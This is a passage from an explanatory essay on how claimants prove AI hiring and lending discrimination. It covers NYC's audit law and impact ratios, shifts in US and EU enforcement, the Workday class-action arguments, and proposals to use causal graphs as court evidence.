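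The claimant still needs some initial facts and may struggle to get them. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else or on what criteria. However, a court may consider the employer's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination.

In a 2025 examination of the evidence needed for claims about AI recruitment, Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at the University of Liège, notes that several courts have ruled on systems that might discriminate without evidence that they did. In 2020, for example, the Court of Appeal found that police in Wales had breached their statutory equality duty because they had never properly checked whether their facial recognition software was biased. Under a duty to check, the organisation that uses a system bears the consequences of not knowing whether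 it is biased. In Britain this duty applies to public bodies, so it wouldn't cover most private employers.

### What the rules require in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to a compulsory discrimination audit. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor examine it every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios:

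Impact ratio = (selection rate of a group) / (selection rate of the most-selected group)

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not disability or age. The law does not set a pass mark, though many people compare the ratios with 0.8, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines.

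An impact ratio expresses the plain gap as a fraction, so it misses the same things. Suppose the groups in the earlier examples were women and men instead of disabled and non-disabled people.

| Employer | Women invited | Men invited | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalises women and employment gaps | 26% | 52% | 0.50 |
| Penalises employment gaps only | 36% | 52% | 0.69 |
| Penalises gaps and adds 16 points for women | 52% | 52% | 1.00 |

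The last employer has a perfect ratio, but its system uses sex directly in every decision, so men could bring a disparate treatment claim against the employer.

New York City's enforcement has been weak. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But when the state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025, auditors found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies, while the city had found one among the same companies.

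US federal agencies have retreated from enforcing disparate impact rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give disparate impact cases as low a priority as the law allows. The EEOC then decided to close its pending charges based only on disparate impact, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining banks for it. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its fair-lending rules, and in December the Justice Department removed it from its regulations for organisations that receive federal funds.

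Applicants can still sue, because none of this repeals the Civil Rights Act, which has expressly allowed disparate impact claims in employment since 1991. But the shift does change which effects a federal agency would examine. In the New York mortgage study, an agency confined to disparate treatment would examine the 1.9-point direct effect and not the 6.1-point indirect effect.

Some states are moving the other way. Under California rules in force since October 2025, an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, can count as evidence in a discrimination case about an automated system. The rules don't prescribe a testing method. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

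The EU AI Act classifies systems for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, manage the risks and document how the system performs, including for particular groups where appropriate. The Act does not prescribe a fairness measure for this work. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

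None of these rules requires a causal measure. An organisation can comply with New York's law without explaining what caused its impact ratios, although it may need an explanation if an applicant later sues.

### The evidence in *Mobley v. Workday*

The Workday case shows what an applicant has to prove when an employer uses another company's software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its tools, but she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law to proceed because Workday has its headquarters there.

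The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from November 10, 2026. In one, Workday opposes nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability, which it says could include millions of people. In the other, it asks the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 applicants who have joined the age claim. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

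Several of Workday's arguments are about causation. It says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages. It also says there is no evidence that its tools scored most of the 15,000 applicants. According to Workday, the three tools in dispute came from two companies, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If so, a single estimate for all employers could hide large differences between them, as the pooled mortgage data could.

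Workday's comparison between employers that used its tools and those that didn't is also weaker than it sounds. The plaintiffs report rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the tools and from nearly 500 that hadn't, which Workday presents as a sign that the tools made no difference. But people join such a lawsuit because employers turned them down, so the comparison selects people by the outcome being compared. Rejection is also the usual result of a job application. If employers rejected 97% of applicants without a tool and 98% with it, almost every plaintiff would report the same experience, even though the tool would have cut the number of successful applicants by a third.

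An auditor could learn more by comparing applicants' success rates by race or age at the same employer before and after it started using a tool. This comparison measures what the practice caused, as a disparate impact claim requires, and it doesn't need a graph of how race or age shapes people's lives. The auditor would still have to check whether the jobs or the applicants changed at the same time.

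### Bringing causal discovery into court

*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022, revised 2025) proposes a more formal approach. An algorithm such as PC generates a draft causal graph from the data, and experts correct its arrows and label each mediator as admissible or as a proxy. These labels determine which causal measure the court should look at.

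Courts use the but-for test to ask whether a harm would have happened without its alleged cause. In a credit case, a court could ask whether the lender would have approved the same applicants if its system had ignored where they lived. But Binkyte and colleagues observe that in cases about AI, courts have tended to ask whether a human would have made the same decision without the system. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed it without the COMPAS score.

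For this second version of the test, Binkyte and colleagues suggest analysing the organisation's past decisions. If these already show an association with the protected attribute, they conclude that the decision would have been the same without the algorithm. That doesn't follow, because human recruiters and a screening system could both invite disabled applicants at half the rate of other applicants and still reject different people. Showing that it discriminated before it bought the software would also be a weak defence for an employer.

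According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposed EU law of that name would have created a rebuttable "presumption of causality" to ease the burden on people harmed by AI, and let them request evidence from developers and users. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The directive's withdrawal hurts claimants, but it affects the causal proposal less than it might seem because, as Binkyte and colleagues point out, the directive covered evidence of compliance with the AI Act, not the code or other material that a causal analysis needs. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that national courts may reach similar results by relying on circumstantial evidence and presumptions of fact. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, which Grozdanovski considers more accessible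 than the equivalent right in EU data protection law. Neither guarantees disclosure, and PC would need the records of thousands of applicants, not an explanation of one decision.

The algorithm is the weakest part of the proposal. A US federal judge can exclude expert evidence if the method isn't reliable, and may consider whether anyone has tested it and how often it is wrong. Opposing counsel could point out that PC did no better than the random-order control on the real datasets in *CausalArena*. *Bazemore* might not make a graph produced by PC admissible, because the objection would be to the method rather than to one missing variable.

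The expert review is more promising, even without an algorithm. If Card and Arcidiacono had each drawn a graph, both would have had to show whether race affected the personal rating and which unrecorded qualities also affected it. The judge would still have had to choose between them, but she could have seen early that they disagreed about what influenced the personal ratings, and that more regressions of admissions decisions would not resolve this. Since each side hires its own experts, a court could require both to submit their graphs and labels before either sees the results, or appoint a neutral expert to list where the graphs differ.

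In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern consider a regulator that has to certify a bank's lending system as fair or unfair. The regulator must therefore choose a definition of fairness and decide how to treat proxies, which it could do before any dispute arises. It would have an advantage over a judge because it could demand missing data, such as applicants' credit histories, before approving the system.
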